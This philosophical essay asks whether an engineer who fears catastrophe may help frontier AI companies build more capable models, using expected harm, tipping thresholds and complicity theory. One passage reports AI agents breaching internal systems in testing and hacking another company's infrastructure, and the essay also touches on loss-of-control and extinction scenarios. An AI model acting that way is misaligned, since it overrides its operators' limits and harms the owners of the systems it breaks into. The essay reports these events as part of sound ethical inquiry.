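# Is It Wrong to Help Build More Capable AI? Expected Harm, Thresholds and Individual Responsibility

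## What the question is and what it depends on

An engineer who thinks that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe has a job offer from a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI systems yet built. She would make training runs more efficient, so that the company gets more out of each hour of computing. She would not choose what the company builds or when its products go on sale. She has to decide whether it would be wrong to take the job.

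Companies advertise jobs that involve making AI more capable. OpenAI's *Training Performance Engineer*, a job notice offering $295,000 to $500,000, seeks someone to find the bottlenecks in large training runs, "enabling OpenAI to train larger, more capable models with the same compute budget" (compute is computing power). A similar notice, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, includes evening and weekend work when a new model launches.

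Capability work is research or engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, or brings more capable systems into use sooner. Whether a person may do such work is a question in applied ethics. It is hard partly because many people together produce a result that none of them could produce alone, and each can say that her own share changed very little. That problem is older than AI, but with AI, experts also disagree about whether the result will be good or bad.

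### From research to release

Researchers begin work on a new model with small experiments to find which designs and methods are worth trying at full size. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development that follows into six stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean a huge number of examples, many of them from the internet. In pre-training, the model learns from those examples for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with further examples and with rewards for good answers, and it takes less computing but a lot of human labour. Developers then build the model into a usable system with an interface, tools and filters. They deploy it to their own staff or to outsiders, then monitor its performance and update it.

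The engineer's work would mostly affect pre-training. But the OpenAI team in the notice builds software for early experiments as well as for the largest runs, and measures its success partly by how quickly ideas become experiments. So her improvements would also help colleagues she might never meet try more ideas.

Google's paper on its Gemini 2.5 models credits 3,295 authors, and *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers* points out that such long lists make it hard to tell central contributors from peripheral ones. In a 1980 article on public officials, cited in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning moral responsibility when many people contribute "the problem of many hands".

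Far fewer people decide on a release, and they too divide the decision. At OpenAI, according to the commentator Goryachev, an advisory group assesses whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the company's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. Peters reported for The Verge in 2024 that the committee can also delay a launch over safety concerns. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on a model called Astra but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The company then announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It said Astra needed stronger safeguards before release. An engineer who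 tunes training runs has no formal place in that chain of decisions, though there would be no model to release without engineers like her.

### Capability work and safety work

Safety work is meant to make AI systems less likely to do serious harm. It includes alignment, which means getting systems to do what people intend, as well as testing systems for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft and misuse. In practice, safety work is often hard to separate from work that makes systems more capable, because a system that does what its users want is also more useful.

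The usual example of safety research that also advances capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers invented it to align models with human preferences, but it also turned chatbots into products companies could sell. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, an inquiry into his own obligations, the interface designer Matuschak (2023) takes this as a sign that "safety" against "capabilities" is a misleading dichotomy. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises against any job at a frontier developer, adds that companies can use even tests for dangerous abilities as targets for improving their products. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours,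 is more favourable to safety staff. Its guess is that a lot of alignment research lowers risk on balance, even where it also speeds up the field, though it acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which research does so.

So a job's label doesn't settle much, and it is more useful to ask what the work changes. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it thought well informed about capability jobs, and published the eleven replies in *Anonymous advice*. One respondent suggested looking at several effects of a project: how much sooner it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that equals people across most intellectual tasks), how much investment it attracts, whether it gives alignment researchers something they need, and who gets to see the results. The engineer does badly on this test, because the same respondent named more efficient training of large models as the biggest category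 of work likely to bring AGI forward, but added that some of this work matters less because other people are doing much the same thing.

Other jobs have become harder to classify. In its guide, 80,000 Hours treated larger training runs as the main source of acceleration and the later refinement of models as a lesser one. That ranking is now dated, because Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when models are used. Someone who fine-tunes finished models for customers may therefore be advancing the frontier, though she could once say that she worked well behind it.

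### Expected harm and one person's difference

An act's expected harm is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of how bad each outcome is multiplied by its probability. An act with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 500 deaths, and no other bad effects, has an expected harm of 1/1,000 × 500 = 0.5 deaths. This figure is an average, so if people performed 1,000 such acts, they should expect about 500 deaths in all. Expected benefit works in the same way, and an act can have both large expected harm and large expected benefit.

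The engineer's decision should depend on how much she changes the probability of harm. Her counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would happen if she didn't, which usually involves replacement, meaning that someone else fills the post or does the same work. Suppose the chance of those 500 deaths is 1 in 1,000 if she accepts and 0.9 in 1,000 if the company hires its next choice. She then adds 0.1 in 1,000 to the chance, so her counterfactual expected harm is 0.0001 × 500, or a twentieth of a death. Without replacement it would be half a death, ten times as much. 80,000 Hours doubts that replacement usually makes such a large difference, because a job offer is some evidence that she would do the work better than the runner-up, and high salaries suggest that the companies are short of talent.

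Many company decisions are lumpy, which makes the sum harder. A lumpy decision, such as whether to release a model, changes in one large step rather than by degrees. Suppose the developer will start training its next model once its engineers have made 20 efficiency improvements of equal size. Twenty is the tipping threshold, the number of contributions at which the decision changes. If the engineers make exactly 20, every improvement is pivotal, because the run would not start without it. If they make 26, the company has a buffer, enough spare contributions that adding or removing one would not change the decision, so the run would start without the engineer's improvement. If they make 15, the run does not start with or without it. She will seldom know in advance which situation she is in, so she has to reason about the chance of being pivotal. Some of her effect would still come by degrees,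 for instance when a run finishes a day early or the same budget pays for a slightly larger model.

That chance may be tiny, and some people think a person may ignore a possible harm if its probability is below a certain level, called a risk cutoff. This is unrelated to the tipping threshold, which is a number of contributions. Whether a person accepts a cutoff can decide the answer. A 1 in 10 million chance of causing a billion deaths has an expected harm of 100 deaths, but a person with a cutoff of 1 in a million would give it no weight.

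### Four questions

Arguments about the engineer's choice tend to run together four questions that can have different answers:

1. Is faster AI development bad overall?
2. How much does one person change it?
3. Can a person act wrongly without changing it?
4. If the act is wrong, is the person also to blame?

Bengio and colleagues list the harms as fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of human control, lost jobs and a weakening of people's own judgement. They list the benefits as gains in healthcare, scientific research, education and productivity. The greatest uncertainty concerns loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find that implausible. Bengio and colleagues, with evidence up to December 2025,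 judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. By August 2026, Axios was reporting that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had breached internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. These incidents fall well short of the loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on the 2025 assessment.

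Even if AI is dangerous, it doesn't follow that developing more capable AI sooner is worse than developing it later. The obvious reason to think it is worse is that it leaves less time to find safeguards and pass laws. 80,000 Hours finds this argument very powerful, but also gives two considerations against it. First, computing power may keep growing while AI research slows, which would make progress more sudden and dangerous once research picks up again. Second, an unusually responsible company that moves fast might keep less careful ones out of the field, if such a company exists.

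The people who responded to 80,000 Hours disagreed about whether capability work does more good than harm overall. One held that, with alignment so far behind, it mainly hastens the destruction of everything. Another saw considerations of similar size on both sides and advised against confidence in any answer. A third thought capability work at a large developer is probably good on balance if the person fosters good faith between that developer, its rivals and the public. 80,000 Hours knew that the people it approached held a range of views, so their replies don't show how common each view is. The replies are also several years old, but they do show that people who know a lot about the subject can still disagree about whether the overall effect is good or bad.

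Some of that disagreement is about how much effect one person has. One respondent accepted that speeding up AI is bad, other things equal, but thought one engineer's part is usually small and easily outweighed by benefits such as better safety research at the company. Another replied, in effect, that the field is small and that its best researchers and engineers account for much of its progress. Both may be right, about different engineers. Counting only direct contributions also misses an engineer's influence on others. Matuschak accepts that his own direct effect is close to nothing, but says that other people copy his work and that the copies attract investors. An engineer who improves training in private has less of this influence than one who publishes her methods.

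Suppose that her effect really is nil, because an equally good candidate would do the same work on the same day. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences would then have no harm to object to. Many people would still feel that something is wrong, and 80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense case for refusing to do harmful work even if it would go ahead regardless. Matuschak asks whether building on these models would make him "party to something essentially noxious". Philosophers call this idea complicity, which means sharing responsibility for other people's wrongdoing because one knowingly contributed to it or took part in it. Its defenders have to explain whom the engineer wrongs if her taking the job leaves nobody worse off.

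Blame is a separate question from wrongdoing. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) gives five conditions that scholars have proposed for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. On this account, people who do wrong are not to blame if they had no real choice or no way of knowing. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict, and hold that responsibility depends on what developers could reasonably have foreseen as well as on what they intended. On that view, good intentions would not be enough to clear the engineer, since she already believes that a catastrophe is possible. She could answer that she foresaw only a vague possibility, and how much foresight blame requires is open to dispute.

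The causality condition is harder to apply to her because it has two readings. If causing a harm means that the harm would not have happened without her, she is not to blame when an equally able replacement would have done the same work. If it means only that her code ran in the system that did the harm, the fact that another candidate would have written the same code does not excuse her.

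## The chance of tipping a company's decision

The engineer might say that her work makes no difference. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) distinguished several versions of this defence. One is "if I don't do it, someone else will", which a person might say about a job in a chemical-weapons laboratory. But the engineer could also say that her share is too small to matter, because so many people contribute to a model that the company would release it without her part, even if nobody replaced her.

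### The bandits and the beans

Glover defended the view that only consequences matter in such cases, so he accepted that an act which makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thought people often claim to make no difference when they do, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), teaching notes on his paper. A donor who says her gift won't make a significant difference to a famine is usually right, but if the gift saves one person's life, it makes a very significant difference to that person.

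People can make a similar mistake about harms that are too small to notice. In Glover's example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are having lunch. Each bandit eats one plate of 100 beans, plainly depriving a villager of a meal. The next week the bandits have moral qualms, so each takes one bean from every plate. The villagers again lose all 10,000 beans, but nobody can taste the difference of a single bean. In Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), the bandits leave pleased with themselves because "each has done no more than sub-threshold harm to each person".

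Glover's answer is the principle of divisibility. When many acts add up to a harm and each has an effect too small to notice, each act counts as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. A bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 plates, each holding 100 beans, therefore does as much harm as one who takes a whole plate.

This principle covers less of the engineer's case than it seems to. Glover contrasted the beans with elections, where a sharp line separates the outcomes and votes beyond it change nothing. A release is more like an election. In the earlier example, where engineers made 26 improvements and 20 were enough to start a training run, no engineer caused a twenty-sixth of the run the way each bandit ate a hundredth of each lunch.

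Dividing the harm equally among everyone involved leads to odd results. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) describes five people who together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person seems to have a good reason to stay with the group, even if she could leave and save someone else who will otherwise die. But her share of the credit doesn't reflect the difference she makes, because the other four would save all 25 without her.

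Asking "what if everyone did it?" doesn't solve the problem either. Glover objected that the answer depends on how one describes the act. The same act can be both "telling a lie" and "telling a lie to prevent a murder", and it would be bad if everyone did the first but perhaps not if everyone did the second. The engineer could likewise describe her choice as taking a capability job, or as taking one at the most careful company she could find.

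### One purchase in 25

A better reply starts from the chance of making a difference. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, Singer (1980) answered critics of his claim that each new vegetarian reduces the number of animals farmers breed. He conceded that no one can say that one customer among millions affects this number. But he argued that if enough people gave up meat, some farms would close or never open, so there must be points at which one more vegetarian makes the difference.

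As an example, Singer supposes that one vegetarian in 10,000 makes the difference that saves 100,000 birds. A new vegetarian then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds, so the expected number she saves is 10 (1/10,000 × 100,000). Singer treats this chance as equivalent to the certainty of saving ten, provided she has no idea whether her own decision is the one that takes demand below the threshold.

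Kagan illustrates the argument with a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on his orders. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order, which leads to 25 more chickens being raised on a factory farm. Her expected effect is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one bird for every bird he sold. She doesn't need to know the size of the crate, because a crate of 144 gives the same result, 1/144 × 144 = 1. Kagan assumes that a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, so he concludes that she shouldn't buy one.

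Kagan points out that a shopper's purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, whether or not she is the 25th customer. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, any of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people buy, no single purchase makes a difference. Even the 50th, which triggers the second order, changes nothing, because the next customer would have triggered it instead. Kagan says that a shopper with no special information must treat a remainder of zero as just as likely as any of the 24 other possible remainders.

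The general formula is:

*Expected harm of one contribution = probability of being pivotal × harm at the threshold*

Harm at the threshold means the extra harm done when contributions just reach the threshold rather than fall one short. If there is one threshold for every n contributions, and crossing it does n times the average harm per contribution, then a person with a 1 in n chance of being pivotal does an expected harm of 1/n × n times the average, or simply the average. This result depends on the 1 in n estimate, which is correct when a person has no idea how close the total will come to a threshold but can be far too high or far too low when she has some idea.

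Kagan accepts this. He imagines a call from the "New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption", who prove to a shopper that orders go out at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. Her purchase would then harm no chicken, and a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, couldn't object to it. Kagan leaves aside the purchase's effect on other people, which he says may be decisive. Glover had discussed one such effect, which he called spirals, as when a political party loses some supporters and others then leave because it looks bound to lose. An engineer who resigns might start a spiral among her colleagues even if the company could easily spare her work.

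Shoppers rarely get calls like that, but an engineer might see her company's schedule every morning.

### Buffers

In 2019 the philosopher Mark Budolfson argued that people often know enough to rule out the 1 in n estimate. *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (Hedden, 2020) quotes Budolfson's main example, in which a man called Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He sells the rest at almost no profit to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If he sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. The threshold is precise, but there is hardly any chance that sales will come to exactly 18,001.

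Crossing the threshold would add 5,000 shirts, so a purchase would add one shirt on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the one that crosses it. Given Richard's sales record, the real chance is far lower, and Budolfson calls the expected effect "essentially zero".

He thinks the meat trade has similar buffers. Wholesalers can sell surplus chickens to dog-food manufacturers, and ranchers can respond to a bad year by feeding their cattle less. He also denies that a rarer effect must be a bigger one. He argues that even if a purchase somehow raised the farm price of animals by a cent, ranchers would hardly change the number they raise.

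Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them. If wholesalers ignore small changes in demand, they will have to make a larger change when they do react. He also thinks Budolfson looks at too short a period. A rancher may raise the same number of cattle this year whatever the price, but if his profits fall, he will have less money next year and may switch to sheep.

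Hedden also replies that Budolfson tells his readers Richard's sales and the exact threshold, whereas nobody has that information about chickens. He doubts that even industry experts could say roughly where the thresholds lie. Knowing that buffers exist isn't enough to show that a buyer is far from a threshold. Hedden grants, however, that the matter can't be settled without empirical evidence, since a person with the right evidence could know that her purchase is harmless.

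Hedden seems to have the stronger argument about chickens. Frontier developers are a harder case because of a possibility he raises in a footnote. Even someone who knows neither the demand nor the thresholds might have reason to think they are far apart, for example if Richard deliberately prints enough shirts to avoid trouble. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in farming, where many independent producers supply the market and none controls the total. But at an AI company, the same managers set the targets, hire the engineers and plan the schedule. A sensible manager doesn't let a launch depend on every engineer, so the company probably has a buffer by design. The buffer may be small, though, if pressure from rivals leads the company to set targets it can only just meet.

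An act's expected harm can count against it even when that harm is below the average. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of 100 chicken dinners, buying a chicken would be wrong even if it raised expected production by only about a hundredth of a chicken. The same goes for capability work. An engineer who thinks that a release would be catastrophic has to show that her effect is small enough for the good she does to outweigh it, and showing that it is below average isn't enough.

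### A worked example with 1,000 contributions

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the engineer knows. Suppose engineers could make up to 1,000 equal contributions to a model, and the company will release it if they make at least T. The release would cause 500 deaths. The engineer is pivotal if the total, including her own contribution, is exactly T.

Suppose first that she has no idea where the threshold is, so T is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. Whatever the total number of contributions, the chance that T equals it is 1 in 1,000, so her expected harm is 1/1,000 × 500 = 0.5 deaths. This is also the average expected harm per contribution. If engineers make 900 contributions, the chance of a release is 900 in 1,000, which gives 450 expected deaths, or 450/900 = 0.5 per contribution.

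Now suppose that she knows the company well. She expects about 900 contributions, and her uncertainty follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20, so that about two times in three the total will fall between 880 and 920. The chance that the total is exactly T is then roughly

1/(20 × √(2π)) × e^(−(T − 900)²/(2 × 20²)).

If T is 900, the second factor is 1 and the chance is about 2%. If T is 800, the company has a buffer of 100 contributions, which puts the threshold five standard deviations below the expected total. The chance then falls to about 7 in 100 million.

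| What the engineer believes | Chance of being pivotal | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| T could equally be any number from 1 to 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Total around 900, T = 900 | 2 in 100 | 10 |
| Total around 900, T = 800 | 7 in 100 million | 0.00004 |
| Total around 900, 90% sure that T = 800, otherwise T could be anywhere | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 |

If T is 900, her expected harm is about 35 times the average for all contributions. So knowing more about the company doesn't always help her defence, because she may learn that the decision is close. Hedden makes the same point about voters, who can use opinion polls to estimate how near they are to the threshold. He thinks that in a close election with a lot at stake, even a tiny chance of deciding the result may be enough to require a person to vote.

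With T at 800, Budolfson's objection works only if she can trust her estimate of the buffer. Suppose she allows a 10% chance that she has misjudged it, in which case T is equally likely to be any of 1,000 values. That possibility adds 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000 to her chance of being pivotal, while the other 90% adds next to nothing. Her chance is now more than 1,300 times higher than it was when she felt sure.

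The result depends on what kind of mistake she might be making. If she could be wrong about T by at most 20, the chance would be at most about 7 in a million, at T = 820, so her doubt would restore very little of the original chance. Being wrong about the spread can matter more. With a standard deviation of 50 instead of 20, the chance at T = 800 would be roughly 1 in 900, almost what it was when she knew nothing.

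A wide spread is also quite plausible, because colleagues don't succeed or fail independently. A shortage of chips, a budget cut or a failed training run could wipe out many contributions at once and bring the total much closer to the threshold than expected. If 1,000 engineers did act independently, each with a 90% chance of contributing, the standard deviation of the total would be only about 9.5.

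With a risk cutoff of 1 in a million, she could ignore a chance of 7 in 100 million but not a chance of 1 in 10,000. So someone with a cutoff also has to ask how far she trusts her estimate of the buffer. She has a motive to trust it too much, since doing so lets her take a well-paid job. Glover similarly worried that if people came to believe that acts which make no difference are permissible, they would use bad versions of the argument to excuse terrible behaviour.

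### A target, a launch date and a safety test

The engineer might tip any of several decisions that come between her work and a release. Suppose managers will approve a model once it scores 80 on an internal test of ability. Her improvement to training is very unlikely to determine whether they approve it if everyone expects a score of about 90, but it might if forecasts range from 78 to 82.

But a company that missed the target would seldom give up. It might lower the target, or train the model for another two weeks. In the second case, the harm of meeting the target is that of having the model two weeks sooner, not the whole harm of releasing it. Suppose that the 500 deaths would occur evenly over the first year after release, and that the company will withdraw the model on a fixed date at the end of that year. Two extra weeks of use would cause about 19 deaths, so a 2% chance of tipping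 the decision has an expected harm of about 0.4 deaths, not 10. People overestimate the expected harm when they multiply the chance of affecting one target by all the harm that advanced AI might do. They can also underestimate it, because a missed target could lead a company to cancel a project that it would otherwise have continued for years.

A launch date works differently, because a launch usually needs many jobs to be finished and has to wait for the slowest one. If the engineer's part has ten days to spare, finishing it a week late delays nothing, but if everyone else has finished, each extra day she takes delays the launch by a day. She may not know which it will be when she joins, but she will probably find out as the date approaches. Kagan imagines a light on the butcher's counter that flashes yellow when the next purchase will trigger an order. An engineer gets the same kind of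 signal when her manager asks her to work through the weekend because the launch depends on it.

For this reason, the average is a better guide to deciding whether to take a job than whether to do a particular task. When she accepts the offer, she doesn't know which models she will work on or how close their deadlines will be. Her expected harm is the chance of tipping each decision she might affect over several years, multiplied by the harm that would result, and added together. At that point she knows almost as little as Singer and Kagan assume. Later, she can find out that many of her tasks make no difference and that a few make a large difference.

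With safety tests, it isn't clear which way she would tip the decision. More capable models are more likely to reach the level at which a company requires stronger safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra, so her work could delay a release. Someone who builds the safeguards might help the model pass and so bring the release forward. Whether that is harmful depends on the test. If it detects the important dangers, passing it may mean that the company releases a safer model than it otherwise would. A weak test could let a dangerous model through, and then whoever made the last repair before it passed might have tipped a harmful decision. If managers would release the model whatever the result, the test isn't a threshold for release.

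When her work has to get through several of these steps, her overall chance of changing the launch date is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that her improvement decides whether the model meets its target. If it does, there is a 1 in 4 chance that meeting the target decides the launch date, and then a 1 in 2 chance that a safety test doesn't hold up the launch anyway. Her chance of changing the date is 1/50 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/400. Each figure after the first has to take the earlier steps as given. For example, a project that only just meets its target may be in trouble, which would make later delays more likely.

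### Work that brings a date forward

Some capability work can have an effect without crossing a threshold. Suppose the engineer makes a 100-day training run 1% shorter, so that it ends about a day sooner. If her colleagues start the next stage as soon as the run ends, and the company releases the model as soon as it is ready, the release also comes a day sooner. Her expected harm is then the number of days she saves multiplied by the harm of having the model one day earlier.

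Adding a threshold needn't change the answer. If the company releases models only on Mondays, most one-day savings don't change the release date, but 1 in 7 moves it forward by a week. The expected gain is 1/7 × 7 = 1 day. This is Kagan's calculation again, and it has the same weakness. If the company has already promised to launch at a conference in May, finishing a day sooner in April only lengthens the wait. The saved day may still be useful, though, because the chips are free for the next experiment a day earlier.

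If the engineer takes the job and finds a way to shorten a run by 1%, the saving on that run is small, but her colleagues may use the same improvement on every later run. If the company spends half its development time waiting for runs to finish, using the improvement on every run would save 0.5% of its development time, or almost two days in a year. She can't dismiss that by pointing to a buffer in the plan for a single release. She could argue that her work gives the company only a month's advantage, because a colleague would have found the same improvement a month later.

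If an earlier release is worse than a later one, it matters that one engineer's work could be quite likely to bring the date forward by a modest amount. This differs from having a tiny chance of deciding whether the release happens.

### Harms with no sharp threshold

The line between releasing a model and not releasing it is fairly sharp, but some of the harms that follow may have no clear threshold. Bengio and colleagues' list of harms included a weakening of people's own judgement. A great many improvements to a chatbot might together have that effect on its users, but it is hard to believe that any single improvement would make the difference. If no single contribution makes anyone worse off, the probability of being pivotal is zero and so is the expected harm.

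Kagan argues that such cases are impossible. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit in which 1,000 people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch increases the current by too little for the victim to notice, but with all the switches on he is in terrible pain. If someone asked him at each number of switches whether he was in pain, he would say no with none on and yes with all 1,000 on. His answer must change somewhere in between, even if only from reporting mild discomfort ten times in 100 to reporting it 11 times. So at least one switch affects how he feels, and anyone who might control that switch has an expected harm to consider.

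The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied that Kagan's argument is too quick because he dismisses the sorites paradox, the puzzle in which adding one grain of sand never turns something that isn't a heap into a heap, although enough grains make one. According to *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (Nye, Youngman and Williams, 2024), she holds that in some cases a single contribution can't make a morally relevant difference. In another of Parfit's examples, many people each add a pint of water to a cart for thirsty, wounded people, and no single pint seems to change how any of the wounded feel. Nefsky still thinks there is reason to add a pint, and has her own account of how a person can help without making a difference.

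Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, shows what is at stake by setting out four claims that can't all be true:

1. Whether an act is wrong depends only on its own consequences, with everybody else's acts held fixed.
2. An act is wrong only if someone can be expected to feel the harm.
3. Sometimes no single contribution changes what anyone feels, though all of them together do.
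4. Contributing in those cases is wrong.

Kagan rejects the third claim and Glover rejects the second. Spiekermann keeps the third, comparing pain to a row of colour patches in which each patch looks the same as its neighbours but the two ends look different. If pain works this way, each step can feel the same as the one before even though the last feels different from the first. He would reject the first claim instead, and say that an act can be wrong because of the harm it could cause together with other people's possible acts.

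Hedden thinks the colour patches show only that people are bad at spotting small differences. If every state of the torture victim were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. It isn't, so some switch must make the pain worse, whether or not the victim can tell which. Two objects can likewise differ in temperature when a thermometer gives the same reading for both. This implies that a person can be in slightly more pain without being able to know it, which seems easy to accept, since most people already believe that they can misjudge a slight change in how they feel.

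Hedden also concedes to Nefsky's side that two outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal, as may be true of two very different careers. Outcomes could then go from good to bad in a series of steps without any step being worse than the one before, so no single contribution would tip the result. Hedden thinks an attractive theory of how to choose between such outcomes would still condemn contributing. But someone who relies on this reply has to accept that theory too, and can no longer get the answer by multiplying a probability by a harm.

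Nye and colleagues agree with Nefsky that these cases may have no sharp boundaries, but they deny that expected-value reasoning needs them, since one can give vague probabilities to vague differences. This is probably the more useful reply for the engineer, who has no exact figures anyway, though it can leave her with only a vague answer.

Nye and colleagues defend the central role of the chance of making a difference mainly with a case about a worker who wants to help organise a union. The day shift needs three organisers. Three of her colleagues will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50% chance, and otherwise none will. She isn't needed if the bill passes and can't succeed alone if it fails. The night shift needs four organisers, and she has a 50% chance of persuading three colleagues to join her. Both campaigns have a 50% chance of success if she takes part, but she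 could make a difference only on the night shift, so it seems clear that she should go there. Nye and colleagues conclude that the strength of a person's reasons to contribute should be proportional to the expected benefit of her contribution.

The same comparison applies to harm. Suppose two teams with equally dangerous projects each offer the engineer a job. The first will meet its target without her, but the second needs one more good engineer to meet its own. She has more reason to refuse the second team's offer, even if both projects would be equally likely to succeed with her.

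Nefsky also objects that this approach condemns too much. It would imply that a person who otherwise pollutes very little acts wrongly if she occasionally drives to the woods for a walk, since the drive has some expected harm. Nye and colleagues reply that a person can have stronger reason to avoid an act than to do it without the act being wrong in the sense that deserves blame or guilt. This reply is plausible for the drive, but it also weakens the case against the engineer, because the expected harm of her work would no longer be enough to show that she deserves blame.

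Nye and colleagues answer that nobody can be completely certain in practice that a contribution will change nothing, and that the reasons involved are much weaker anyway when it seems certain to change nothing. If an engineer had good grounds for putting her chance of tipping a release at 7 in 100 million, and she saved the company no time, she would be responsible for very little expected harm. Anyone who still thought it wrong for her to take part would need a reason other than expected harm.

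## Responsibility without a clear effect on the outcome

Suppose the engineer's chance of making the difference to whether a release happens is that small, and an equally good candidate will take the job if she turns it down. Many people would still hesitate to say that she does nothing wrong by accepting. Philosophers have explained this hesitation in several ways, some of which fit her case much better than others.

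### Acts that harm together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that X and Y shoot him at the same moment, and that either bullet alone would have killed him. X can truthfully say that his shot made no difference, and so can Y. If only an act's own effects could make it wrong, neither man would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that even an act that harms nobody can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

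This seems to fit the earlier example in which engineers made 26 improvements and 20 were enough to start a training run. The run would have started without any one of the engineers, but together they made it happen. If the run leads to great harm, each improvement is one of a set of acts that together caused it.

Deciding which acts belong to the set is difficult. Parfit proposes that it contains only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes bystanders such as Fred Astaire, because Parfit would have lived if only X and Y had acted differently. Among the 26 engineers, though, any seven could have stopped the run by withholding their improvements, so there are 657,800 smallest groups. Parfit grants that his principle needs an addition when there is no single smallest group.

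A company's hierarchy causes a further problem. If the chief executive could have called off the release by himself, he alone is the smallest group that could have prevented the harm, and every engineer falls outside it. The same reasoning would excuse the soldiers in a firing squad whose commander could have told them to stop. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why someone whose act makes no difference should count as a member of the harmful group. She adds that Parfit later admitted that his principles did not cover the acts he meant them to cover.

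In *What We Together Do*, a draft he described as very rough, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to sets of acts altogether and asked instead what each person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had reason to think that he was killing someone, so each acted wrongly in the ordinary sense. If they had agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because he made it likely that the other would fire. The case is harder if they made no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot. Parfit thinks the answer then depends on why they shot. They might deserve blame if, for example, each wanted to shield the other from responsibility for the death.

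This is a reason to look at the engineer's motives and at what she does before she starts work. If she tells two friends she will join the company if they do, she may help to recruit them, and that would be an ordinary effect of her action. Parfit also thinks that someone who judges acts by their consequences ought to refuse if she would lose nothing by refusing and there is even the slightest chance that enough others will refuse. But the engineer would give up a well-paid job, and Parfit accepts that the case changes when a person would be making a pointless sacrifice.

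### Joining a shared project

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that a person takes part in a collective action when she intends to do her part in a shared project. Nefsky illustrates this with two people building a sandcastle. If one of them fills a bucket with water to mix with the sand, that is part of building it, but not if she plans to pour the water over the other's head. Everyone who takes part can say "we did it", and Kutz holds them all accountable for the consequences, including those they didn't intend.

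This fits the engineer better than it fits most of the people philosophers discuss. Drivers don't intend to do their part in warming the climate. Katz, in the *Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy* (2023), argues that shoppers don't join in a retailer's project either, because they only want the goods. But he accepts that the retailer's employees do, since they share the aim of selling goods at a profit and each works towards part of it. An engineer who improves training is doing her part in building a more capable model, and she couldn't excuse herself by saying she disliked the project. On Kutz's account of the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, an airman who opposed the raid but flew to avoid a dishonourable discharge still took part in it.

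But a person can be accountable for a harm without having acted wrongly. In another of Kutz's examples, two friends go on a picnic. While one fetches the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket over it. The first friend may owe the gardener an apology, because it was her picnic too, but she did nothing wrong. The engineer, unlike her, has some reason to expect harm, but Nefsky doubts that this is enough. If a person knows in advance that taking part won't affect the harm, it isn't clear why becoming one of its authors should make her act wrong.

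Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, turns this doubt into a dilemma, using Parfit's example of the water cart. Someone who thinks her pint would be useless has no reason to see pouring it into the cart as doing her part to relieve anyone's thirst. If the reply is that pouring it expresses concern, she could express that concern just as well by holding up a banner and keeping the water.

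The first half of this dilemma doesn't help the engineer much. The company pays her because her work is useful to the project, even if the project would succeed without her. The second half helps her more. If joining is wrong because of what it expresses, she could take the job and publicly oppose the company's plans, which would express something quite different.

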